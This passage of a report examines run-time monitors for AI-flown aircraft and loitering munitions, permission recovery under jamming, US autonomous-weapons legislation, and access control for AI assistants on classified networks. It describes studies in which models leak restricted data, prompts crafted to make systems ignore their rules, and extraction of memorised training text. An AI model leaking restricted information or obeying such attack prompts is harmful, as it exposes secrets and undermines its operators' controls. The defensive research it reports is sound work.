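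No team could have put that much new code through ordinary certification between flights. Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the team did not change the jet's "safety trips", the automatic protections that cut in when the aircraft reaches a limit. As a result, he said, every test was low risk, no more dangerous than a normal F-16 flight. Gizmodo reported that the safety pilots never had to use their own switches in the dogfights. That is a good result, but a fuller test of the monitor would record how often the trips cut in and whether each activation was correct.

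Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, did put a monitor under deliberate pressure. In September 2024 they flew a system called Guardrails on the X-62A, with a human pilot in place of the AI model. The pilot had orders to try to break limits on height, g-force and position. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with a backup command:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

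The weight λ (lambda) is close to 0 when the aircraft is well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at the edge. To find the edge, Guardrails repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and checks whether it would keep the aircraft within its limits. Guardrails is built on barrier functions but does not apply the inequality with α directly, because doing so would require calculating dh/dt, which takes too much computation for a model as complex as an aircraft's.

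The researchers count all 14 test points, over five flights, as successes. The jet stayed between its height limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed against both, and it stayed inside its permitted airspace when the pilot rolled hard towards the boundary. But it exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the designers had simplified how the jet's controls respond. It also bobbed up and down near the height limits as control passed back and forth. The excess g-force did no harm here, but a designer who needs a hard limit would have to set the monitor's threshold lower. Singletary runs 3Laws, a company that turns this research into products, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

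The evidence for using a barrier-function monitor with a neural network comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulated X-62A flown by a network that had learned by trial and error. The monitor prevented safety violations after the researchers tuned it. Flight tests have since moved closer to this combination. *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, mentions tests of the real jet with both outside autonomy software and safety constraints.

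The AI agents have meanwhile become more capable. During 2025, Test Pilot School students flew more than 100 test points with agents trained to evade missiles, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*. In 2026, an agent using a live infrared sensor intercepted a real aircraft 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). These results measure the agents' skill and are not evidence that a monitor would catch a mistake.

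### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. They have no safety pilot on board, so software has to handle emergencies that happen too fast for a remote operator to respond to.

On 6 April 2026 one of them, a YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that the autopilot had miscalculated the jet's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* traces the fault to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. General Atomics corrected the software, and flights resumed on 21 May.

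This real aircraft had the same problem as the overloaded boat. A monitor that took its weight and balance figures from the same calculation would also have predicted the wrong flight path, and its backup controller might have flown the jet no better. The crash is a good reason to give the monitor its own data and a backup controller with a long track record, as F-16 test teams can do.

Both CCA designs have since fired missiles. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert launched an AIM-120 at a target that existed only as data. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 2026) reported a similar shot by the YFQ-42A. The tests show that the aircraft can release a weapon in flight, but they provide no figures on run-time monitors.

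### The Pentagon's guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends run-time assurance as one of its methods for testing autonomous systems. It describes a "deterministic 'wrapper'" around the software under test that can force the system into a fail-safe condition. Because the wrapper always responds the same way to the same inputs, engineers can check its behaviour.

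The main benefit for testers is that they can try any algorithm that fits the wrapper's interface and explore extreme manoeuvres without losing the vehicle each time something goes wrong. According to the guidebook, the wrapper should also speed up test cycles, give some protection against corrupted code, and produce records that can support certification.

According to the guidebook, the monitor adds complexity, uses computing power and needs its own verification. Above all, defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is "a significant challenge". The boat had one boundary and a simple formula, but a combat aircraft has limits on height, speed, g-force, fuel and distance from other aircraft, and a manoeuvre that stays within one limit can break another.

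The guidebook allows the anomaly detector to use machine learning, which works against its other suggestions. As with an enforcement gate, the simple check should take precedence, so a learned detector might trigger the backup earlier but should never prevent the fixed limits from triggering it.

### Hazards that are not physical limits

A run-time monitor works for hazards that can be expressed as physical limits. Engineers need a quantity that sensors can measure, a model that predicts how commands will change it, and a backup manoeuvre that keeps it within bounds. Height above the ground, distance to a boundary and the g-force on a wing all meet these conditions.

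A run-time monitor cannot determine from sensor data alone whether a target is lawful. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, to spare soldiers who are surrendering, and to refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No sensor measures surrender or military advantage. Whether a target is lawful can also change while the sensor data stays the same, for example when a commander learns that the men beside a truck are medics.

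An engineer could still write a plausible formula for h, such as an image classifier's probability that a vehicle is military, minus 95%. If the classifier gave 97%, the monitor would let the weapon fire. But the classifier is another AI model and may be as wrong as the one under supervision, so a proof about h would guarantee only that the classifier's score was high. A high score would not settle whether the harm would be excessive either, since a military truck may be parked outside a hospital. There is also no physical equation for how the score changes with the drone's next command.

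The guidebook's claim that run-time assurance "ensures the ethical deployment of autonomous systems" by enforcing predefined constraints is therefore too strong. A monitor can prevent some unlawful attacks by keeping a drone out of the airspace over a town or disabling its weapon outside a set area, but it cannot distinguish an ambulance from an ammunition truck inside that area.

The Air Force has a similar policy for its uncrewed jets. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters", but a human operator still decides whether to release a weapon.

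## Permission to use a weapon and how it is lost and regained

A person who decides to release a weapon often does so minutes before it strikes, and may not know exactly which vehicle it will hit. Until the strike, the software has to keep the weapon within the limits that person intended, which it can do only if somebody has turned those limits into conditions a computer can check.

### A commander's limits as software conditions

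Suppose a commander allows a loitering munition to attack rocket launchers in a valley between 14:00 and 14:40. The table shows six conditions, with invented figures, that could express this order.

| Limit | Condition the software checks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The target is inside the marked area, with a margin for navigation error | False satellite signals shift the measured position |
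| Time window | The munition will hit before 14:40 | The situation on the ground changes before the window closes |
| Target class | The image classifier has rated the vehicle a rocket launcher, at 95% or more, for three seconds | A decoy or a lorry looks like a launcher |
| Protected sites | No hospital, school or other listed site is within 500 m | The list is out of date |
| Sensor health | The camera works, and two navigation systems agree to within 20 m | Both systems make the same error |
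| Operator confirmation | The operator has approved this target in the last five minutes | The operator was looking at an old picture |

The munition may attack only if all six conditions hold, and a missing value counts as a failure. The last condition also makes the munition semi-autonomous rather than autonomous under US policy.

An error in the list of protected sites is especially dangerous because the sensor data may not reveal it. During the US war with Iran, a missile attack on a school killed 175 people, mostly young girls. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report technology scholar Kevin Baker's argument that Maven, the system used to identify targets, selected the school based on outdated information, since the building had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If he is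 right, a gate that relied on the same database would have allowed the attack.

Limits set beforehand are sometimes the only control a commander has. Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, give several reasons why live supervision may not work in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. An enemy can cut the link, a defensive weapon may have to react too fast for a person to supervise, and one person may have too many machines or too much information to follow. They point out that commanders can still restrict when, where and how a system operates, and can have abort criteria programmed in advance. But the people who set these limits have to anticipate the legal and moral problems before the weapon leaves.

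### Delegation and permission

The commander's decision to delegate an attack and the software's permission to carry it out can change separately. Oktenli bases his argument on this difference in a second essay for the Modern War Institute, published in August 2026.

Let D be the set of actions that the commander has delegated, and P(t) the set that the software may carry out at time t. A sound design keeps

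P(t) ⊆ D

at every moment, which means that the software is never permitted to do anything the commander has not delegated. It will often be permitted to do less. If smoke covers the camera at 14:10, P loses the attack while D stays the same. Once the smoke clears, the software can restore the attack by itself, because the commander never withdrew it.

If the commander instead cancels the attack at 14:10, D itself shrinks. A better sensor picture should not then reinstate the attack, since only a new order can do that.

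If the link is down, the cancellation does not arrive. Unless the order requires further confirmation, the munition may still attack until 14:40, half an hour after the commander changed his mind. A rule that permission lapses unless the operator renews it every five minutes would cut that half hour to five minutes at most. It would also let the enemy disarm the munition by jamming the link for five minutes, and the shorter the expiry time, the less jamming is needed.

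### The stop rule in Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

If the launcher in the valley drives off at 14:35 and the munition cannot catch it by 14:40, the munition has to break off the attack or, if the link is up, request more time.

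The directive asks designers to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the aims of the mission. It says explicitly that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". It lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failure, but a munition that permanently stopped its attack at the first sign of interference would be of little use, even though it would comply with the stop rule.

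The directive does not specify when a weapon that has stopped may start again. It mentions a "state transition matrix", which describes how a system can move from one operating state to another, and changes to this matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. Engineers could write the conditions for regaining permission into the matrix, but the directive contains no instruction to do so.

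### Oktenli's recovery rule

Oktenli describes a loitering munition that loses its data link and satellite navigation while smoke or decoys spoil its view. It correctly gives up permission to attack. Then a clean position update arrives, or the link returns for a few seconds. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, it restores full permission at once, on evidence hardly better than before. An enemy who controls the interference can then influence when the weapon can fire.

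He argues that permission should contract immediately and recover slowly. Engineers use the same principle, hysteresis, to stop equipment from switching back and forth around a threshold. A thermostat set to 20 °C might turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21, so the boiler does not start and stop every minute.

The rule has four parts:

1. Before fielding, designers write down what must be true for each kind of action. Navigating, transmitting, nominating a target, tracking it, recommending an attack and carrying one out each get their own conditions, which lawyers and operational reviewers can examine.
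2. Losing and regaining permission follow different rules. The failure of a mandatory condition takes effect at once. Recovery takes evidence that lasts, corroboration from an independent source, fresh input from the operator, or some combination of these.
3. A recovered permission stays tied to the evidence that earned it. If the target track, the navigation solution, the sensor frame, the model version or the policy changes before the weapon acts, the old permission does not carry over.
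4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself and plot the weapon's permissions over time while they do so.

Oktenli reports no trial of the rule and leaves the figures to each programme. The first two parts apply ordinary engineering practice to a new problem, but the third needs more work. A camera may produce 30 frames a second, and if every new frame cancelled the permission, the weapon could never fire. Designers would have to decide which changes matter. A new frame that continues the same track probably does not, but a new track that begins after the vehicle has passed behind trees does, because it may belong to a different vehicle.

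### Interference in pulses

Suppose an enemy jams the munition's navigation in nine 10-second pulses, with 10 clean seconds between them. One version of the software has a single threshold and restores permission whenever the signal is clean. The other restores it only after 30 clean seconds in a row.

| Time in seconds | Signal | Single threshold | 30 clean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Jammed | May not attack | May not attack |
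| 10–20 | Clean | May attack | May not attack; the count reaches 10 |
| 20–30 | Jammed | May not attack | May not attack; the count returns to zero |
| 30–160 | Alternating | May attack in every gap | May not attack |
| 160–170 | Jammed (last pulse) | May not attack | May not attack |
| 170–200 | Clean | May attack | May not attack; the count rises to 30 |
| After 200 | Clean | May attack | May attack |

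The single threshold restores permission after each of the nine pulses, and the enemy knows exactly when this happens. If the munition needs six seconds to settle on a target and begin its dive, every gap between pulses is long enough for it to do so. The enemy can move the real launcher during the pulses and show a decoy in the gaps.

The 30-second rule prevents this for as long as the pulses continue, but it also bars the munition from attacking for 200 seconds, although the signal is clean for 110 of them.

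It also lets the enemy block permission with less jamming. One second of jamming in every 30 leaves clean runs of only 29 seconds, so permission never returns. Under the single threshold, the enemy would have to jam continuously to get the same result. Oktenli warns that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. He treats this as a reason for slow recovery, but requiring an unbroken clean run makes short bursts more effective.

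A running count would be harder to exploit. For example, the software could add one point for each clean second, up to 30, and subtract two for each jammed second, down to zero. Any jamming would still remove permission at once, and permission would return only when the count reached 30. Under the 10-second pulses, the count never rises above 20 after the first pulse, so the munition stays disarmed. After a single one-second burst, the count falls from 30 to 28, and permission returns two seconds later.

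If the enemy jams for a share f of the time, the count changes on average by

(1 − f) − 2f = 1 − 3f

points per second, as long as it is not at either end of its range. To keep the munition disarmed, the enemy now has to jam for at least a third of the time instead of a thirtieth.

Both rules also give credit for a false signal that looks clean. This weakness is the best reason to include Oktenli's other conditions for recovery. For example, a camera that compares the ground with a stored map can expose a false satellite position that the receiver has accepted.

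### The sanctuary objection

An enemy who knows that jamming narrows a weapon's permissions has a strong reason to jam continuously. No recovery rule helps then, because there are no seconds without jamming to count, and the area within the jammer's range becomes a sanctuary for the enemy.

Oktenli raises this objection himself. He answers that a weapon with full permission would be no better at detecting targets through the interference and would attack on worse evidence. Designers also don't have to remove every permission. They can still let the weapon navigate, sense, hold a track, change position, relay data or return to a set area. They could also let it attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

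The first half of this reply is right but does not remove the sanctuary. A munition that tracks a launcher without attacking it leaves the launcher free to fire. The munition cannot relay the launcher's position over a jammed link, and its battery runs down while it waits. Tracking the launcher is useful mainly if the jamming stops in time, or if the munition has another way to pass the position to a weapon that can use it.

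Independent sensors are the better answer to jamming. Jamming satellite signals should remove only the permissions that depend on those signals. If the munition can also find its position with a camera and a map, the enemy has to blind the camera as well. A jammer that transmits continuously is also easier to find and attack. Jamming will still protect some areas from attack, and how much of this protection a commander can accept depends on what the weapon is for.

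### A mass attack and a munition near civilians

Suppose ten missiles approach a ship together at 300 m/s. The ship's radar detects them at 15 km, so they will arrive in 50 seconds. The ship's automatic gun needs four seconds to stop each missile, so it can stop all ten in 40 seconds.

If one second of interference at the start removes permission to fire, and the gun then has to wait for 30 seconds without interference, it has 19 seconds left. That is enough time to stop four of the ten missiles, and the other six hit the ship. If the wait is two seconds, the gun loses only three seconds in total and has time to stop all ten.

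The ship needs less evidence, so it can use the faster rule. The radar measures each missile's position relative to the ship, so a false satellite position matters little. An object flying low over open sea at 300 m/s, straight at a warship, is unlikely to be civilian. It could be a friendly aircraft, but the commander can reduce that risk by keeping friendly aircraft out of the gun's sector.

Continuous jamming is much harder for the ship to handle. Permission to navigate, sense and track will not protect the ship if its gun may not fire. The ship needs a second sensor that the jammer does not affect, such as an infrared camera, and conditions that let the gun fire on that sensor's evidence. Oktenli's idea of a useful set of remaining permissions works here only if that set includes the use of force.

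The loitering munition, by contrast, can circle for 40 minutes, so a 30-second wait uses about 1% of its flight, while a mistaken attack could kill people who live along the valley road. The scene may also have changed by the time the signal clears, since a bus can pull up beside the launcher during half a minute of interference. Regaining permission to attack should therefore require a new check of the surroundings and, if the link allows, a new confirmation from the operator.

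If the enemy jams for the whole 40 minutes, the munition has to leave without attacking, and the launcher may kill people in that time. But the commander may be able to send another weapon, whereas the ship gets no second chance. A 30-second rule that suits the munition would get the ship sunk, which supports Oktenli's view that no single figure should apply to every system.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

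In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to make several run-time features a legal requirement. They are in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets US defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons and military AI systems would have to:

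- allow human operators to supervise them
- include methods for intervention or termination
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of target-selection data and logic

The draft would also ban lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026).

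The list of features closely matches a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). The committee incorporated substantial parts of that bill. Its wording is weaker than the list suggests, because it requires every feature only "to the maximum extent practicable" and the first three only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that a munition without a data link needs no means of intervention.

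O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's measure would effectively override the president's order to update Directive 3000.09 by keeping humans in decisions to kill. If the final law includes these qualifiers, the measure would leave the Pentagon more freedom than they describe.

Kelly's bill calls for manual control as a fail-safe when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". A pilot on board can take the controls, but a drone's operator has to do so over the link that the enemy is jamming. An uncrewed weapon therefore needs a fail-safe default that works without human input, such as breaking off the attack.

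The committee's main source does contain such a default. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, repeats the directive's stop rule and also requires a means for people to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways.

Coons and Reed exempt supervised defences against saturation attacks, which suits the ship and its 50 seconds. A second, more surprising exemption covers weapons that no operator continuously monitors, provided that the defence secretary finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, notifies the congressional defence committees, and receives no objection from them within 30 days. This exemption makes sense if supervision adds little safety, but the secretary would need good comparative data to support the finding.

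Records could supply some of that data. Kelly's bill calls for enough detail on target selection, decision logic and operator actions to allow a review after the attack. A loitering munition normally destroys its memory when it hits, so it would have to transmit the record beforehand, and jamming may prevent that.

Neither bill sets conditions for regaining permission after interference. But the committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's version includes cases where a system selected a target against the commander's intent but did not attack. Before anyone is killed, such reports could reveal weapons that regain permission too early.

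None of this had become law by early December 2026. The committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9. A motion to move towards debate in the full Senate needed 60 votes but failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212, Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. That version separately requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

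In the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put safeguards into the bill. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still considering additions on 3 December. The committee's provisions could change or be removed when the two chambers agree on a final text.

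### How well operators use a veto

A means to intervene is useful only if somebody notices the error in time and acts on it. Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of human control that a NATO research team developed. The person needs a real choice between courses of action, a way to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do.

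A stop button provides only the second of these. Without the others, the system has what delegates at UN talks have called nominal human control, in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame. The ship's operator would have four seconds to check each missile before the gun fired at it, which is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to judge whether the radar is right.

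Experiments suggest that people also defer to machines even when the people have better information. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task that involved monitoring gauges. Half had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it missed 41% of those events, compared with 3% for the students without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, the students using it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although they knew the gauges were accurate.

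*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on simulated drone strikes, with more than 500 participants in total. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

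Neither experiment used trained crews or real weapons, and people who are accountable for real deaths may be harder to sway. But participants in the drone experiment made their own choice before the robot spoke, whereas an operator with a veto usually sees the machine's choice first, which may make independent judgment even harder.

These results count against weapons that fire unless somebody objects. Requiring confirmation is safer, but an operator who defers to the software will confirm its mistakes too. It would be better to have the operator identify the target before seeing the software's answer, and to hold fire if the two answers differ. There is enough time to do this with the munition over the valley, but not on the ship.

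## Controlling what AI can read and disclose on classified networks

Nobody can take back a disclosure, so controls on a classified network must act before a person or program reads or sends anything. The oldest is *mandatory access control*, in which administrators set the rules centrally and users cannot change them, even for files they wrote. A reference monitor applies the rules to every attempt to read or send data.

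### The Bell–LaPadula rules

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the best-known set of rules for the US military in 1973. It has two main parts:

- **No reading up:** a user may not read a file above the user's own level.
- **No writing down:** a user may not write to a file or channel below that level.

Without the second rule, someone with a Top Secret clearance, or malicious software running under that person's name, could copy a secret to a place where anybody could read it.

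A label can also include compartments, which limit a subject to the people who work on it. If a user has level Lᵤ and compartments Cᵤ, and a file has level L and compartments C, then the user may

read the file if L ≤ Lᵤ and C ⊆ Cᵤ

write to the file if Lᵤ ≤ L and Cᵤ ⊆ C

An analyst with a Secret clearance and access to an Iraq compartment therefore cannot read a Secret file in a China compartment.

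Taken literally, the second rule would stop this analyst from sending any unclassified email. In practice, people do lower-level work in a separate session or on a separate network, and a few trusted programs and officials may move information to a lower classification level after a review.

The Bell–LaPadula rules still appeal to designers of AI systems. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, adopts them as its main policy because disclosure is the main risk in the settings it covers, and because the host system rather than users must impose the policy.

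### Why a language model strains the rules

A copy of a file can keep the file's label. A language model reads passages from many files and writes new text, and it leaves no reliable record of which passage influenced which sentence. The only safe assumption is that the output may contain anything the model has read. *ACE* (2025), a security design for apps built on language models, expresses this as a *join*:

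label of the output = highest level among the inputs, plus all of their compartments

If a model reads nineteen unclassified articles and one Top Secret report, its summary is Top Secret, even if the summary contains nothing from the report.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the consequence label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless. Military computing had this problem in the 1960s, when some systems raised a file's classification to the highest level in use. For example, checking a spelling while writing a Top Secret briefing could make a shared dictionary Top Secret.

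*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests fuzzy labels that estimate how much of each source an output contains. These could help officials decide which documents to review first, but they are a poor basis for releasing anything, because an output that contains very little of a source can still reveal an informant's name. Controlling what the model reads is more practical.

### Three designs for one query

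In a hypothetical case, an analyst with a Secret clearance asks an AI assistant which warships are in a foreign port. The data store holds two Secret satellite reports that show four frigates, and a Top Secret report in which a dockyard informant says a submarine will arrive on Tuesday. The correct answer mentions the frigates and gives no hint of anything more, since even "I cannot discuss the submarine" would leak Top Secret information.

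| Design | What the model can draw on | What prevents the leak | Does it enforce "no reading up"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to withhold | All three reports | The model's obedience | No |
| Filtered search | The two Secret reports | Software that checks labels before the model sees any text | Yes, if the labels and the user's identity are right |
| Model trained on everything | Whatever its weights retain of all three | Nothing reliable | Only if every user may read all the training data |

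A model instructed to withhold a Top Secret report from a user cleared only to Secret has already read the report when it starts to answer, so the report is protected only if the model follows the instruction. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) measured how well models follow such instructions. They gave each of 233 databases four roles with different access rights, then asked four models to answer permitted questions and refuse forbidden ones. A deterministic program supplied the correct decisions for about 55,000 combinations of question and role.

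GPT-4o-mini, given only an instruction, refused 71% of the forbidden questions in one set of databases and 76% in the other. When a second model call checked each database query before it ran, the figures rose to 86% and 95%. With the same check, DeepSeek-R1's refusals of forbidden questions in the first set fell from 92% to 87%, although it also refused fewer permitted ones.

These models are small and old. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke row-level access rules in only 2.8% of 298 test cases, compared with 50% for DeepSeek-Coder. But even 2.8% is far too high for Top Secret files, and greater ability does not always help. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks on fourteen models and found that those better at following instructions tended to leak more, presumably because they also follow an attacker's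 instructions better.

Zhang and colleagues also found that two factors contribute independently to leakage and that their product predicts the total well. The first is the share of sensitive text that an attacker can get the search to fetch, and the second is the share of that fetched text that the attacker can get the model to print. If the search fetches 60% of the sensitive text and the model prints half of that, 30% leaks. Training and instructions reduce only the second factor. A filtered search reduces the first to zero for forbidden files, so the product is zero however the model behaves.

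### Experiments on filtered search

An ordinary search ranks passages by how well they match the question, regardless of who is asking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested this with 300 documents, 100 from each of three invented company departments. In 300 probes, a user from one department asked about another's documents. Without a filter, 98–100% of the probes returned at least one forbidden passage, compared with none when a filter was used.

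The researchers also tried 90 prompts written to trick the system into ignoring its rules. These retrieved forbidden data in 62–80% of cases without the filter and in none with it. The filter added about 19 milliseconds to answers that took several seconds.

The experiment found zero leaks, which the design guarantees as long as the system identifies users correctly and every document has the right label. All the labels in the experiment were correct, so the result shows that the software works but does not estimate leaks on a real network where some labels are wrong.

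The timing of the filter also matters. If the search picks the five closest passages and then discards the forbidden ones, it may return nothing when the store holds many forbidden files. In Arceo and Narsing's test of this arrangement, the share of relevant passages that reached the user fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000. Filtering inside the database, before the ranking, avoids the problem.

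Access rules inside the database can also close gaps that application code leaves open. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of this research, cites a test in which such rules cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. At the 0.2% rate, an agency with 100,000 queries a day would have 200 leaks a day.

Even when a filter hides files from the results of a search on a shared index, the statistics used to rank results can reveal whether those files contain particular words, according to *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026). A separate index for each classification level removes this source of leakage.

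Wrong labels are harder to fix. If someone mistakenly marks the informant's report Secret, the filter will let the analyst see it. DefenseScoop reported that an August 2026 notice to industry described high error rates and frequent over-classification in the Pentagon's current process. The AI tools in the department's pilot programme might correct some of these errors, but they could also make new ones faster than anyone can check them.

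### Systems in US agencies

Public accounts suggest that US agencies mainly use filtered search. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes systems that keep classified documents in separate libraries and run a commercial model on secure servers. The software searches only the library that the analyst is allowed to use, then passes the results to the model. Many of these systems delete the questions and answers when a session ends, and the model does not learn from them.

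In German's example, an analyst who works on Iraq can ask about US warships in the Persian Gulf, but a question about Chinese military technology returns nothing because neither the library nor the model's training data includes classified documents on China. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that if every analyst's AI assistant had all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window".

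Raymond runs a company that prepares data for these systems, and much of German's account comes from people who sell them. The account explains the intended design well but includes no audit of how often the systems return the wrong file. Agencies may also configure them differently.

### What a model retains from its training

A model trained on classified files can disclose their contents without searching the files. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test for this. Researchers take a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50.

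A single attempt understates the risk, because a model's answers vary. If it reproduces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Thousands of users could produce that many attempts without any of them intending an attack.

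*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, which found that memorisation increases with model size and with repetition in the training data. Researchers could reconstruct some copyrighted books almost completely from models with public weights. A whole intelligence report should be harder to extract than a popular book, because the book probably appears in the training data many times and the report perhaps only once. But an informant's name may recur in hundreds of reports, which could make it easier to extract than a whole report.

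High reproduction rates can also be misleading. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the extreme case of asking a model to repeat text that is already in the prompt. The model succeeds about equally often with text it has never seen, so its success is not evidence of memorisation. Testers can account for this by comparing reproduction rates for training passages and similar passages from outside the training data. An agency could compare how often a model reproduces real informants' names and invented ones.

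A model that passes such a test can still disclose a secret by paraphrasing it, as Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*. In the port example, "expect a submarine early next week" would do as much damage as the original sentence.

### The classification of model weights

Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose that a person may use a model fine-tuned on sensitive documents only if that person is allowed to read all of them. This rule applies the join again, with the weights as the output. Weights trained on even one Top Secret report become Top Secret and take on the report's compartments.

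If ten analysts have Secret clearances and two of them also have Top Secret ones, a model trained on all the files can serve only those two. A model trained only on the Secret files can serve all ten but lacks the Top Secret information. Ten compartments allow 1,024 combinations of access, and no agency would train a model for each. Bhatt and colleagues look for a group of users and a set of documents that everyone in the group may read. Microsoft sells a version of this method to companies.

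Less restrictive approaches do not give the same guarantee. Output filters cannot determine whether an answer came from a document the user is not authorised to read. Dividing the model into parts does not work well either. According to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from general ability without damaging the model.

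Differential privacy adds noise during training and provides a mathematical guarantee. Adding or removing one document changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where the designer chooses ε (epsilon). For k related documents, the limit is e^(kε). With ε at 1, the limit is about 2.7 for one report but about 485 million for twenty reports on the same informant, so the guarantee gives that informant no protection. A much smaller ε would help, but it would require more noise, which would make the model less useful.

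In March 2026, the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* relays this report from MIT Technology Review. Until then, models could read classified data but could not be trained on it. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, admit only company staff with clearances, and try unclassified data first, according to The Decoder.

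These precautions protect the data during training but don't determine who may use the finished model. That should depend on the highest label and all the compartments in its training data.

### Aggregation

Facts that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined. For example, a harbour notice closes a channel for one night, a purchase order sends submarine parts to the same harbour, and a roster cancels leave there that week. Each item is unclassified, but together they may reveal when a submarine will dock.

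The join, which gives an output the highest classification among its inputs, would label a conclusion drawn from three unclassified files as unclassified, even though the conclusion may be Secret. A filtered search would not prevent this either, because the analyst is allowed to read each file. A person might need weeks to find the three files among millions, but a model with a good search tool could connect them in one query.

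US rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new, but someone must first notice what it reveals. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automated declassification might speed up such revelations by giving adversaries more items to combine.

As with a drone's sequence of permitted actions, a simple rule can block answers that combine listed topics, such as harbour closures and submarine parts, and a second model can send other suspicious answers to an official. Both checks will miss some combinations, so it makes sense for answers drawn from large collections to stay on the classified network, even when every source is unclassified.

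### Guards between networks

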